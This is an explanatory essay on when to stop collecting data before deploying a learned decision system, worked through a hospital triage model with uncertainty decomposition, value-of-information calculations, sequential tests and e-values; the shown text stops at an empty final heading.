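# When to stop collecting data and deploy a learned decision system: reducible uncertainty, irreducible uncertainty and stopping rules

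## The decision to deploy and the two kinds of uncertainty

A learned decision system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. Before an organisation lets such a system make or guide decisions that can do serious harm, someone has to judge whether the evidence about it is good enough or more is needed. A stopping rule is a procedure for making this judgement from the data collected so far.

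Suppose a hospital's emergency department has trained a triage model that uses a patient's age, vital signs and complaint on arrival to estimate the probability that the patient will need critical care. Nurses currently do the triage. The hospital can start using the model now, drop it, or collect more cases and decide later. Each choice can harm patients. A model that misses critically ill patients delays their treatment, and one that raises too many false alarms fills beds that others need. Dropping the model or waiting also does harm if the model is better than current practice.

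Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.874. Given one patient who became critically ill and one who did not, the model assigns the higher risk to the first about 87% of the time. They also projected that, per 10,000 visits, AI triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These projections rest on assumed thresholds and illness rates, and Ashour and colleagues call for prospective validation at several centres before routine use. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists emergency patient triage among high-risk uses. The rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

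### Training data and test data

The hospital could want more cases either to improve the model through training or to test how good it is. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* also distinguishes training data, which are used to fit the system's learnable parameters, from testing data, which are used to evaluate the system independently before it goes into service. Developers keep the two separate because a model usually does better on the cases it was trained on than on new ones.

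The hospital has enough training data when further cases would hardly improve the model's predictions. It has enough test data when it knows the model's error rate precisely enough to choose between the model and the nurses. A model may have learned everything it can from its inputs but have been tested on only forty critically ill patients. Another model may have been tested on thousands of cases that show beyond doubt that it performs badly.

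Existing trials show how much the amount of test data matters. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review published in October 2026, found rates of under-triage (setting the urgency too low) between 2% and 17.2%. The lowest rate came from 9 errors in 581, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 3%, though a stricter definition of under-triage may explain part of the low figure. Another trial found 14 errors in 126 assessments, or 11%, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 7% to 18%. A clinic willing to accept 10% could not tell from the second trial whether the tool qualified. Retraining the tool would not answer the question either, because the new version would have its own error rate to measure.

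### A coin of unknown bias

Much of the writing on when to stop collecting data starts by dividing uncertainty into two parts, usually illustrated with a coin. If the coin may be bent, we don't know how often it lands heads in the long run or how it will land next.

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if the process generating it were fully known. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads exactly half the time still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process, which in this example means not knowing the coin's bias. A thousand tosses would give a close estimate of the bias but would not make the next toss more predictable. In the triage case, some patients with the same recorded age, vital signs and complaint deteriorate and others recover, and that variation is aleatoric as long as the model has only those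 measurements. If the training data contain very few such patients, the model's estimate of how many deteriorate is also epistemically uncertain.

A single probability does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown, so that every bias is equally likely. The probability of heads is one half for both. They add that the distinction may not matter to someone who has to decide at once. It matters when the decision can wait or when one can learn more, as in the hospital's case.

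### History of the terms

The vocabulary came into machine learning from engineering. By the 1990s, official guidance on earthquake hazard in the United States told analysts to keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate throughout their work. *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press), a panel's review of this guidance, questioned this separation. An analyst can describe earthquakes near a site as random, or as the product of faults whose number and position are unknown. Both descriptions give about the same estimated mean hazard, but the second contains far more epistemic uncertainty. The panel also observed that a rational person should bet the same way on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is all aleatory, and after it, when the coin is hidden under someone's hand and the uncertainty is all epistemic. The panel thought a decision should depend on how much of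 the total uncertainty later findings might explain. If the estimated hazard rises above the legal limit after a plant is built, the owner faces an expensive retrofit, whereas a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain.

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) made the engineers' distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty pragmatic by calling uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, either by gathering more data or refining the model. Engineers still use the two categories. For example, *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) applies them to structural safety.

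Machine-learning researchers used the terms before 2017, but *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) credits much of their popularity to work by Yarin Gal and co-authors. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) opens with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Kendall and Gal argued that a system able to assign high uncertainty to such a mistake might have avoided the crash. They defined epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". This version no longer mentions the modeller or the option of refining the model, and researchers still disagree about what "reducible" should mean.

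### Splitting the total

A rule that uses this distinction needs a number for each kind of uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) describes the two standard ways to calculate these numbers. Both start with a weighted collection of models that are plausible given the data. We write y for the outcome and θ for the model.

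One way measures uncertainty by variance:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The first term on the right, the mean of the variances, is the aleatoric part. It is how much the outcome would still vary if a given model were true, averaged over the models. The second term, the variance of the means, is the epistemic part and measures how far apart the models' predictions are.

With the coin, let y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If every bias is equally likely at first, the total variance of y is 0.25, of which about 0.167 is aleatoric and 0.083 epistemic. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the epistemic part has fallen to about 0.002 and the aleatoric part has risen to about 0.248. The hundred tosses have removed nearly all the uncertainty about the coin's bias, but the total is still 0.25 and the next toss is no easier to predict, so someone tracking only the total would see no change.

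The other way measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance between two outcomes and 0 for a certainty:

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

Here the aleatoric part is the expected conditional entropy, which is the average of the individual models' entropies. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is how much we expect to learn about which model is right by seeing the outcome.

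Suppose two models are equally likely to be right about a patient. If both put the risk at 0.5, the averaged prediction is 0.5 and its entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model puts the risk at 0.1 and the other at 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit. But each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, and the remaining 0.531 bits are epistemic. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first situation to several doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who make contradictory diagnoses.

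| Risks given by two equally likely models | Entropy in bits: aleatoric + epistemic | Variance: aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 + 0 | 0.25 + 0 |
| 0.13 and 0.87 | 0.557 + 0.443 | 0.113 + 0.137 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.469 + 0.531 | 0.09 + 0.16 |

In the middle row, the aleatoric part is larger when measured by entropy, but the epistemic part is larger when measured by variance.

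In practice, developers get the plausible models in one of two ways. With a deep ensemble, they train several neural networks separately on the same task. They take the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions as the aleatoric part, and subtract it from the entropy of the averaged prediction to get the epistemic part. With a Bayesian neural network, they start with a probability distribution over the network's weights, update it on the data, draw many sets of weights from the updated distribution, and do the same calculation on the predictions those weights produce.

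### The simple rule

The split suggests collecting more cases while the epistemic part dominates and, once it is small, either stopping or measuring something new. Heiss and colleagues consider labelling more cases more promising when the epistemic part of a model's uncertainty dominates across a dataset, and recording more features of each case more promising when the aleatoric part dominates, provided that good candidate features exist. Their example is a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Data on more houses will not distinguish two with the same price and floor area, but adding the location may. For the hospital, the new feature might be a blood test on arrival. Adding a feature typically increases the epistemic part, because a model with more inputs has more to learn.

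*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) contains similar guidelines for single inputs, which are written reviews that a model sorts by sentiment. Under these guidelines, automation is safe when epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are both low. Inputs with high epistemic uncertainty are queued for labelling and further training, and those with high aleatoric uncertainty go to a human.

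Some evidence supports the idea behind the rule. Heiss and colleagues compared ensembles trained on smaller and larger versions of six text datasets. For their larger ensembles, the estimated epistemic part fell with more data on all six, while the aleatoric part showed no such fall and rose on average. They call the estimates noisy and their experiments too limited. Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split helps in active learning, where the system chooses which cases to have labelled next. In two of three small problems, choosing by the epistemic part gave clearly better predictions after 150 rounds than choosing by total uncertainty; in the third there was little difference. But this result doesn't show whether the split helps decide when to stop collecting data, which is what the hospital needs to know.

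*When, Where, How* (2026), a study of active learning on tables of data, tested a version of the stopping rule. In each round, the researchers tracked the largest information gain that any candidate label offered. It fell steadily from about 0.1 to about 0.002 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), much as the rule assumes. They then checked how each run would have done if it had stopped when the gain dropped below a threshold. This improved κ, their measure of predictive performance, by at most 0.010 over stopping every run at the same fraction of its budget, so the information gain helped very little in deciding when to stop.

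The rule also covers only training data. A small estimate of epistemic uncertainty, if correct, means that more cases of the same kind would hardly change the model's predictions. Experiments give reasons to doubt such estimates. The hospital would still need test data to find out how often the model misses a critically ill patient.

### What the rule leaves out

Neither decomposition accounts for how much each kind of error matters. If the hospital would accept 19 needless escalations to catch one critically ill patient, it should escalate anyone whose risk is above 5%. Suppose two equally likely models put a patient's risk at 0.1 and 0.9. The epistemic part is 0.531 bits, but it doesn't affect the decision because both risks are above 5%. If the models instead put the risk at 0.03 and 0.07, the epistemic part is only about 0.006 bits, or about 2% of the total, but the right action depends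 on which model is correct. A rule based on the size of the epistemic part would have the hospital collect more data on the first kind of patient and stop on the second.

The epistemic part of the uncertainty also doesn't measure how much work it takes to collect data. To label a case for the triage model, someone has to follow the patient until the outcome is clear. This may take a clerk five minutes or a specialist an afternoon, but the epistemic part is the same number of bits either way.

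Delay can also harm patients. If the projection by Ashour and colleagues held at this hospital, every 10,000 visits spent collecting data would mean 12 to 38 missed critical cases that the model would have caught. If the model is worse than the nurses, the delay protects patients instead. A department with 100,000 visits a year and a clinic with 5,000 could have the same epistemic uncertainty, but a delay of the same length would affect many more patients at the department.

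Finally, the rule does not specify where the next cases should come from. Ashour and colleagues found only two paediatric studies for their review. A hospital that goes on collecting adult cases will learn more about adults but perhaps nothing about children, even if the epistemic uncertainty about the cases it has becomes very small. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains after any amount of data from one source, although a single observation from another would remove it. Young calls the set of data collection methods under consideration the acquisition class.

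## Decision theory: when more evidence is worth its cost

The economist John Maynard Keynes raised the question of when to stop gathering evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), in the chapter *The Weight of Arguments*. He distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because the conclusion rests on more relevant knowledge. For example, the hundred coin tosses described earlier left the probability of heads at one half but added weight.

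The stopping problem is to decide when further evidence is no longer worth the trouble of collecting. It arises because, if more weight is always better, it seems that one should keep collecting evidence forever. Keynes saw that a stopping point must exist but found no clear principle for locating it.

*The Weights of Evidence* (2008), an article on the burden of proof in court, argues that Keynes's concept of weight belongs to one special decision, whether the evidence is ripe for a decision on the merits. It says that judges should generally make that decision and juries should then decide the merits. Decision theory instead considers the two questions together, treating waiting for more evidence as a third option beside deploying the triage model and keeping the nurses, with its own costs and benefits.

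### Why free evidence never lowers expected utility

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proved in the 1920s that free information never makes a decision worse on average. His short proof was not published until 1990, as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931, and the statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces this history.

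The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone has to choose an action and can first run an experiment that costs nothing. According to the theorem, choosing after the experiment has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now, and higher if the result might change the choice.

To prove this, write P(e) for the probability of result e, and U(a | e) for the expected utility of action a given that result. Someone who chooses now must take the same action whatever the result would have been. The best they can expect is

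max over a of Σ P(e) U(a | e)

where the sum runs over the possible results. Someone who runs the experiment can choose the best action for each result, and expects

Σ P(e) [max over a of U(a | e)]

Let a* be the best action without the experiment. Because a* is still available after any result, the best action given that result is at least as good as a*. Averaged over all results, choosing after the experiment is therefore at least as good as choosing a* without it. The two are equally good on average only if a* is still a best action after every result that could occur.

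The theorem shows that free evidence helps on average, but it can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. In an example from *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024), someone is deciding whether to go out. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is raining, and the three are equally likely. Going out therefore has an expected value of 7, so it is better to stay in. If they can find out for free whether it is raining, they will stay in when it is and go out when it isn't, which is worth 10 on average. This raises the expected value of their decision from 8 to about 9.3. But if it is windy, they will go out and get 6, when without the information they would have stayed in and got 8.

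### What the theorem assumes

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists several assumptions behind the proof. One is that the experiment doesn't change the thing it measures. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello is sure a match is dry because he lit it earlier, though lighting it used it up. A triage trial could break the same assumption if the nurses came to rely on the model during the trial and grew worse at triage without it. The decision maker must also expect to update correctly on the result and then choose the best action. The theorem holds in standard expected utility theory but fails in evidential decision theory, where an action can count as good because it is a sign of something good that it doesn't cause.

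The standard theorem also requires the possible pieces of evidence to be true and not to overlap. Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that is rose, teal or ochre with equal probability. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Someone who takes either answer at face value will raise the probability of teal from a third to a half. They will then accept a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise, which they would rightly have refused before asking. They can avoid this mistake by considering how the owner chose the answer as well as the answer itself. A hospital can make the same mistake if it reads a supplier's published results without asking how the supplier selected them.

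### Adding cost and delay

An experiment is worth running only if its expected gain exceeds its cost plus any harm from delay. Under this stopping rule, the hospital should collect more data if some available way of doing so meets that condition, and should otherwise decide now.

Pettigrew defends this as a general answer to when inquiry should stop. One should stop when another available action, whether a different investigation or something other than inquiry, has a higher expected utility than continuing. If only one decision is at stake, inquiry should end when every remaining source of evidence would either leave the choice unchanged or take more time or money than it is worth. It can also make sense to abandon an inquiry that was worth starting. Pettigrew's example is a detective who learns, while working through a day of CCTV footage, that a DNA test is cheap.

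By contrast, Pettigrew points out that someone who cared only about having accurate beliefs would always expect some further evidence to improve them, unless they were already certain. That evidence might be unavailable or too expensive. A hospital that set out to remove all its epistemic uncertainty would therefore stop collecting data only when it ran out of patients or money.

Feduzi's *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence* (2010) gives a different reply to Keynes, arguing that in practice people often decide when to stop by judging how complete their information is. To do this they have to estimate their "relevant ignorance", which includes things they don't know that they don't know. Feduzi accepts that this isn't a rational principle for stopping. The approach gives the hospital no threshold, but it draws attention to possibilities missing from an expected-utility calculation.

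Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, compare the cost-based approach with two more familiar study designs. In a fixed-precision study, researchers use as few observations as they can to bring the risk of a wrong choice below a set level, such as 5%. In a fixed-budget study, they reduce that risk as far as a set budget allows. Researchers therefore have to choose the error level or the budget beforehand. Chick and colleagues question whether the same error level can be right both when an observation costs a hundredth of a cent and when it costs $100,000. They instead minimise the sum of the sampling cost and the expected loss from a wrong choice, which determines the sample size and error rate.

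Both parts of the sum must be in the same unit, which can be money or patients. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) studies a model from 1963 that measures both in patients. A fixed number of patients need one of two treatments. Half of the trial's participants get the worse treatment, and after the trial everyone else gets the treatment that did better. A longer trial makes the final choice more reliable but leaves fewer patients to benefit from it.

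### The value of perfect information and of a sample

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the unknown quantity exactly before deciding. No study of that quantity can be worth more, so the hospital can reject any that costs more than the EVPI. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from seeing a study of a given size, before subtracting its cost. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) illustrates how the EVSI approaches the EVPI as the number of samples grows.

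Suppose the hospital has compared the triage model with the nurses on 100 patients. The model's benefit is the harm it prevents by catching critical cases minus the harm it causes through false alarms, measured in units worth €100. The benefit averaged 1 across the 100 patients, with a standard deviation of 10 between patients. The hospital had no strong opinion beforehand, so its probabilities for the true average benefit now form a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1. Keeping the nurses has a benefit of 0 by definition.

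If the hospital had to decide today, it should deploy the model. But there is still a 16% chance that the model is worse than the nurses, in which case the average loss would be about 0.53 per patient. Perfect information would let the hospital avoid that loss, so the EVPI is 0.16 × 0.53, or about 0.083 per patient. In general, for a mean m and a standard deviation s,

EVPI = s × Ψ(|m|/s), where Ψ(z) = φ(z) − zΦ(−z)

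Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the area under it to the left of −z.

The EVSI has the same form, but s becomes the standard deviation of the change that the study is likely to make to the estimated mean. Chick and colleagues give this as

s(n) = √(nσ² / [n₀(n₀ + n)])

where n is the number of further patients, σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes, and n₀ is the number of patients that the hospital's present knowledge is equivalent to. With σ = 10 and n₀ = 100, s(n) is about 0.71 for 100 further patients and 0.89 for 400. The EVSI is then about 0.025 and 0.059 per future patient.

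To find out whether a study is worthwhile, the hospital multiplies the EVSI by the number of patients the decision will affect. The table uses assumed values of 100,000 for this number and 2 units for the cost of following one study patient.

| Further patients | EVSI per future patient | Gain over 100,000 patients | Cost of study | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.002 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
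| 100 | 0.025 | 2,510 | 200 | 2,310 |
| 400 | 0.059 | 5,920 | 800 | 5,120 |
| 1,600 | 0.076 | 7,620 | 3,200 | 4,420 |
| Perfect information | 0.083 | 8,330 | – | – |

The best size under these assumptions is about 680 patients. For a clinic that will use the model on only 5,000 patients, a study of 100 would gain about 126 units and cost 200, and every other fixed size would also cost more than it gained. The clinic's EVPI is 417 units, which is more than the cost of the 100-patient study, so the EVPI alone would not have ruled that study out.

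The table leaves out delay. If the nurses continue to do the triage during the study, the hospital gives up an expected benefit of 1 for every patient seen during that time. The study of 400 patients is therefore worthwhile only if it delays deployment by fewer than about 4,800 visits, which is two and a half weeks in a department with 100,000 visits a year. The hospital could avoid this loss by using the model during the study and withdrawing it if the results were bad, but it would then have to accept the risk to patients and find another way to learn what the nurses would have done.

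The EVSI also depends on what the study measures. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) uses the EVPI as an upper limit when deciding whether to fund a pilot of an AI system, and calculates the EVSI for the specific pilot. In a shadow run, the system's outputs don't affect anything, so people can observe its errors but not the value it adds. Srivastava therefore sets the EVSI of a shadow run to zero for learning about value, though the run may still be worth doing to learn about risk. Srivastava demonstrates the framework only on synthetic cases, but the same limit applies to triage, where a silent trial could show how many critically ill patients the model would flag but not whether doctors would act on its warnings.

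### How the two kinds of uncertainty affect a study's value

The hospital's uncertainty about the average benefit is epistemic. Suppose it had followed 1,600 patients and again found a mean of 1. The standard deviation would then be 0.25, and the EVPI would be about 0.000002 per patient. Over 100,000 patients, perfect information would be worth about 0.2 units, a tenth of the cost of following one patient. The hospital still wouldn't know whether the benefit was nearer 0.5 or 1.5, but it would deploy the model either way.

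If the mean were 0 and the standard deviation still 0.25, the EVPI would be about 0.1. This is more than in the original example, even though the epistemic variance is a sixteenth as large.

For a given uncertainty about the average, the aleatoric variation between patients does not affect the EVPI, but it makes each patient less informative about the average. If the standard deviation of individual outcomes were 20 instead of 10, 100 further patients would be worth about 0.002 per future patient instead of 0.025, and the study would be worth slightly less than its cost of 200 units. If the standard deviation were 5, the same 100 patients would be worth 0.059, as much as 400 patients in the original example. The hospital may therefore gain more from a less noisy comparison, such as having the model and a nurse assess the same patients, than from a larger study.

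### Looking more than one step ahead

The hospital can look at the results as they come in and decide each time whether to continue, instead of fixing the size of the study in advance. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) describes a simple rule for stopping when the EVSI of the next group of patients falls below the cost of including them.

If the hospital applied this rule to one patient at a time, it would never start the study. One more patient would typically move the estimated benefit by about 0.1, so the estimate is very unlikely to fall from 1 to below 0. The EVSI of that patient is less than 10⁻²⁵ per future patient. But a study of 400 patients has a net gain of 5,120 units.

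This can happen because the value of information doesn't always show diminishing returns. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) attributes this observation to Radner and Stiglitz (1984). If there are only a few possible actions and one is currently clearly best, evidence that hardly changes the probabilities can't change the choice, so it is worthless. In the triage example, the first 25 patients are worth 0.002 per future patient and the next 75 add 0.023. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, show that someone comparing many identical alternatives on a limited budget often does better by ignoring some than by measuring them all a little.

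A one-step calculation also ignores the option to continue. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on when to stop searching for better solutions, gives an example in which each observation costs 1/8. The first always returns 0, and the second returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first observation is worth nothing by itself, so a one-step rule stops immediately. Making both observations has an expected value of 1/2 and costs 1/4, for an expected net gain of 1/4. In another example from the paper, a diagnostic test has no value by itself but reveals which of several further tests will be worth running.

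Backward induction avoids the error by starting from the end. Suppose the hospital must decide by a certain date. On that date, it will choose whichever action looks better given its results. One stage earlier, for each set of results it might have by then, it compares the value of deciding immediately with the expected value of collecting one more batch and then deciding. The larger of the two is the value of having reached that point with those results. The hospital repeats this for each earlier stage until it reaches the present. *Optimal Stopping with Gaussian Processes* (2022) gives the calculation as

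V(t) = max{ y(t), E[V(t+1) | results so far] }

where y(t) is the value of stopping at stage t, and V(t) is the value of acting optimally from then on. The one-step rule puts y(t+1) in place of V(t+1), as if the hospital would always have to stop after the next batch.

For example, suppose the hospital can follow 100 patients and then, if it wants, 300 more at a cost of 600 units. It works out the later choice first. The 300 are worth their cost only if the estimated benefit after the first 100 is between about −1.04 and 1.04, because further from zero, the extra patients are too unlikely to change the decision. The hospital can calculate today that the estimate has about a 52% chance of falling in that range. The two-stage plan uses 257 patients on average and has an expected net gain of about 5,350 units, compared with 5,120 for committing to all 400 from the start.

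Looking one step ahead is sometimes enough. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026), a paper on machine learning across many devices, describes the monotone case, in which once stopping looks better than taking one more step, it will look better at every later stage too, so nothing is lost by stopping. The triage study isn't a monotone case. Stopping now looks better than following one more patient, but a run of poor results could bring the estimate close to zero and make it worthwhile to follow more patients.

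Full backward induction is often hard because the hospital needs a value for every set of results it might see. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) observes that methods for planning a sequence of experiments have mostly left out the decision to stop. A hospital that can't do the full calculation can still compare studies of several sizes, as in the table, so that it doesn't stop just because data from one more patient would have no value.

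### Objections

All these calculations depend on the hospital's starting probabilities. Suppose three people agree that the standard deviation is 1 but put the mean benefit at 0, 1 and 2. Their EVPIs are about 0.40, 0.083 and 0.008 per patient. The supplier of the model may honestly see little point in a study that a sceptic considers essential. More data would bring their opinions closer together, but they disagree about whether to collect it.

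Overconfidence has an even larger effect. If the hospital thinks the standard deviation is 0.25 when the evidence only justifies 1, it will value perfect information at 0.2 units instead of 8,330 and stop collecting data. The hospital can repeat the calculation with several plausible priors to see whether the recommendation changes. It can also use statistical rules that need no prior, including versions of the cost-based procedures developed by Chick and colleagues.

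Some organisations would rather not settle on a single prior, and would instead choose the action with the best worst case. The theorem about free evidence can then fail. Pettigrew discusses an urn, devised by Daniel Ellsberg, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on "yellow or black" wins with probability two thirds, whereas a bet on "yellow or red" could have any probability from one third to one. Someone who looks at the worst case prefers "yellow or black". But if they learn that the ball isn't yellow, they will switch to "yellow or red", because black may then have no chance while red has at least one in three. Since they can foresee this switch, they would pay not to find out whether the ball is yellow. A hospital that judged the triage model by its worst case could also have reason to refuse free data. *Value of Information under Imprecise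 Probabilities* (2026) uses a set of probabilities in place of a single prior, and values information separately for each decision rule.

The hospital must also decide how bad each kind of error is. If it gave more weight to needless escalations, the estimated benefit of a model that raises many false alarms might fall from 1 to 0, and the EVPI would rise from 0.083 to 0.40. The calculation can't determine these weights, and patients may not agree with whoever pays for the study. Choosing the sample size another way doesn't avoid this judgement. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* argues that every stopping boundary in a trial is already an implicit decision function, and that coherent decisions have to maximise expected utility. On this view, a hospital that follows 400 patients because that is customary has implicitly traded the cost of the study against the risk of a wrong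 decision, on terms that nobody can see or question.

A more serious problem is that the calculation covers only the possibilities included in it. The triage example has one unknown, the average benefit, and assumes that it is the same for study patients and future patients. If the hospital later uses the model for children or during an epidemic, the benefit may differ. The EVPI is an upper limit on what the hospital can gain by learning the average benefit, but not on what it can gain by learning that the assumption is wrong.

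A change of scale can have the same effect. Srivastava describes a hypothetical system in which 1% of actions are unsafe and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. The organisation will accept losses of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 cases a day, the expected loss is $219,000 even if nobody checks the system's work, which is within the limit. At 1,644 cases a day, the unchecked loss would be $1.2 million. Reviewers who can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe actions among them would reduce this only to about $828,000. More pilot data would improve the estimate of the error rate, but would not show whether the reviewers could keep up with more cases.

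The hospital can add possibilities to the calculation as it thinks of them. For example, it can allow for a separate average benefit in children, about which it has no data. The EVPI for using the model on children may then be large even when the EVPI for adults is close to zero. But the hospital can't add possibilities that nobody has thought of, which are part of what Feduzi calls relevant ignorance. A low EVPI is therefore a good reason to stop studying the question the hospital has modelled, but it isn't evidence that this was the right question to model.

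## Statistical rules that need no prior

Some stopping rules need no starting probabilities, unlike expected-utility calculations. Most of these rules limit how often the hospital will reach a wrong conclusion, however good or bad the model actually is.

### Wald's sequential test

The best-known rule of this kind is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945) described in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It compares two specific hypotheses after every observation and stops as soon as the evidence for one over the other is strong enough.

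Suppose the hospital runs a fixed version of the triage model on new patients and counts a failure whenever the model sets the urgency too low. It wants to deploy the model if the failure rate is 1% and reject it if the rate is 2%, and it accepts a 5% chance of either mistake. The test then works as follows:

1. The hospital starts a running total at 0.
2. After each patient, it adds the logarithm of the probability of that result at a 2% failure rate divided by its probability at 1%. A failure adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693. A success adds ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.01015.
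3. If the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, the hospital concludes that the rate is 2%. If it falls to −2.944, the hospital concludes that the rate is 1%. Otherwise it moves on to the next patient.

With no failures, the hospital needs 291 successes to accept the lower rate. Each failure cancels about 68 successes, so with one failure it needs 359. Five failures among the first 56 patients would end the test in favor of the higher rate. Unless its total had crossed a boundary earlier, the primary-care trial with 9 errors in 581 would have finished with a total of about 0.43, far from either boundary.

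The boundaries limit the error rates because any series of results that ends at the upper one is at least 19 times as probable at a 2% failure rate as at 1%. This is true of every such series, so the total chance of ending there when the rate is 1% is at most a nineteenth of the chance when it is 2%, and therefore at most 5.3%. The same argument applies to the lower boundary, and the two error rates add up to at most 10%.

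By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 850 patients on average if the rate is 1% and about 680 if it is 2%. A fixed-size study with the same error rates needs about 1,550. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis, but their result doesn't cover true rates between 1% and 2%. At a true rate of about 1.4%, the total tends neither up nor down, so the average rises to about 1,230 patients, and a single run can last longer than the fixed-size study.

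### The problem of repeated looks

The hospital can't get the same benefit by repeating an ordinary significance test. Suppose the model and the nurses are equally good. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If the hospital instead tests after every 100 patients and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding is about 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. Half of these false findings favour the model. With no limit on the number of tests, the hospital is certain to find a difference eventually.

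This happens because each look at the data is another chance for random variation to push the result past the stopping threshold, and the hospital then stops before data from later patients can correct it. Stopping at a striking result also tends to exaggerate the estimated size of the effect.

A simple correction divides the 5% among the looks, so a hospital planning ten looks would require significance at 0.5% each time. This is stricter than necessary, because successive looks share most of their data. With five equally spaced looks, a level of about 1.6% at each is enough, compared with 1% under the simple correction. Either way, the hospital must choose the number of looks in advance.

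### E-values and confidence sequences

An e-value removes that restriction. It is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true.

For example, suppose the hospital wants to rule out a failure rate of 2% or more. It starts with 1, multiplies by 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 after each failure and by 0.99/0.98 = 1.0102 after each success. If the true rate is 2%, the expected multiplier is

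0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 1.0102 = 1

and if the rate is higher, the expected multiplier is below 1. No plan for when to stop can therefore give the gambler an expected profit. One such plan is to stop on reaching 20 units. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were more than 5%, this plan would leave the gambler with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible. The hospital can therefore reject the hypothesis whenever the e-value reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of error, however often it looks. It can also pause when its money runs out and resume the following year.

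With no failures, the e-value reaches 20 after 296 successes, only five more than Wald's test needs. If the hospital bet on a failure rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, it would need only 157 successes, but each failure would cut the e-value by 95%. The hospital has to choose each bet before seeing the result.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimation. After each patient, the hospital calculates a range for the quantity it wants to know, and there is a 95% chance that every range in the whole sequence contains the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives this assurance only for a single sample size chosen in advance. For outcomes with a known standard deviation σ, one standard confidence sequence is

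mean ± (σ/n) × √[(n + ρ) × ln((n + ρ)/(0.0025ρ))]

where n is the number of patients so far, and ρ is a number the hospital chooses beforehand to make the range narrowest at a particular sample size.

This protection makes the ranges wider. In the earlier comparison with the nurses, the benefit averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 10 between patients. If the average stays at 1, an ordinary interval excludes zero after 385 patients, while a confidence sequence takes about 920, even with the best choice of ρ. But if the average is 2, the same sequence excludes zero after about 260 patients, so a hospital using it could stop sooner than one committed to a study of 385.

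### Error control and the value of more data

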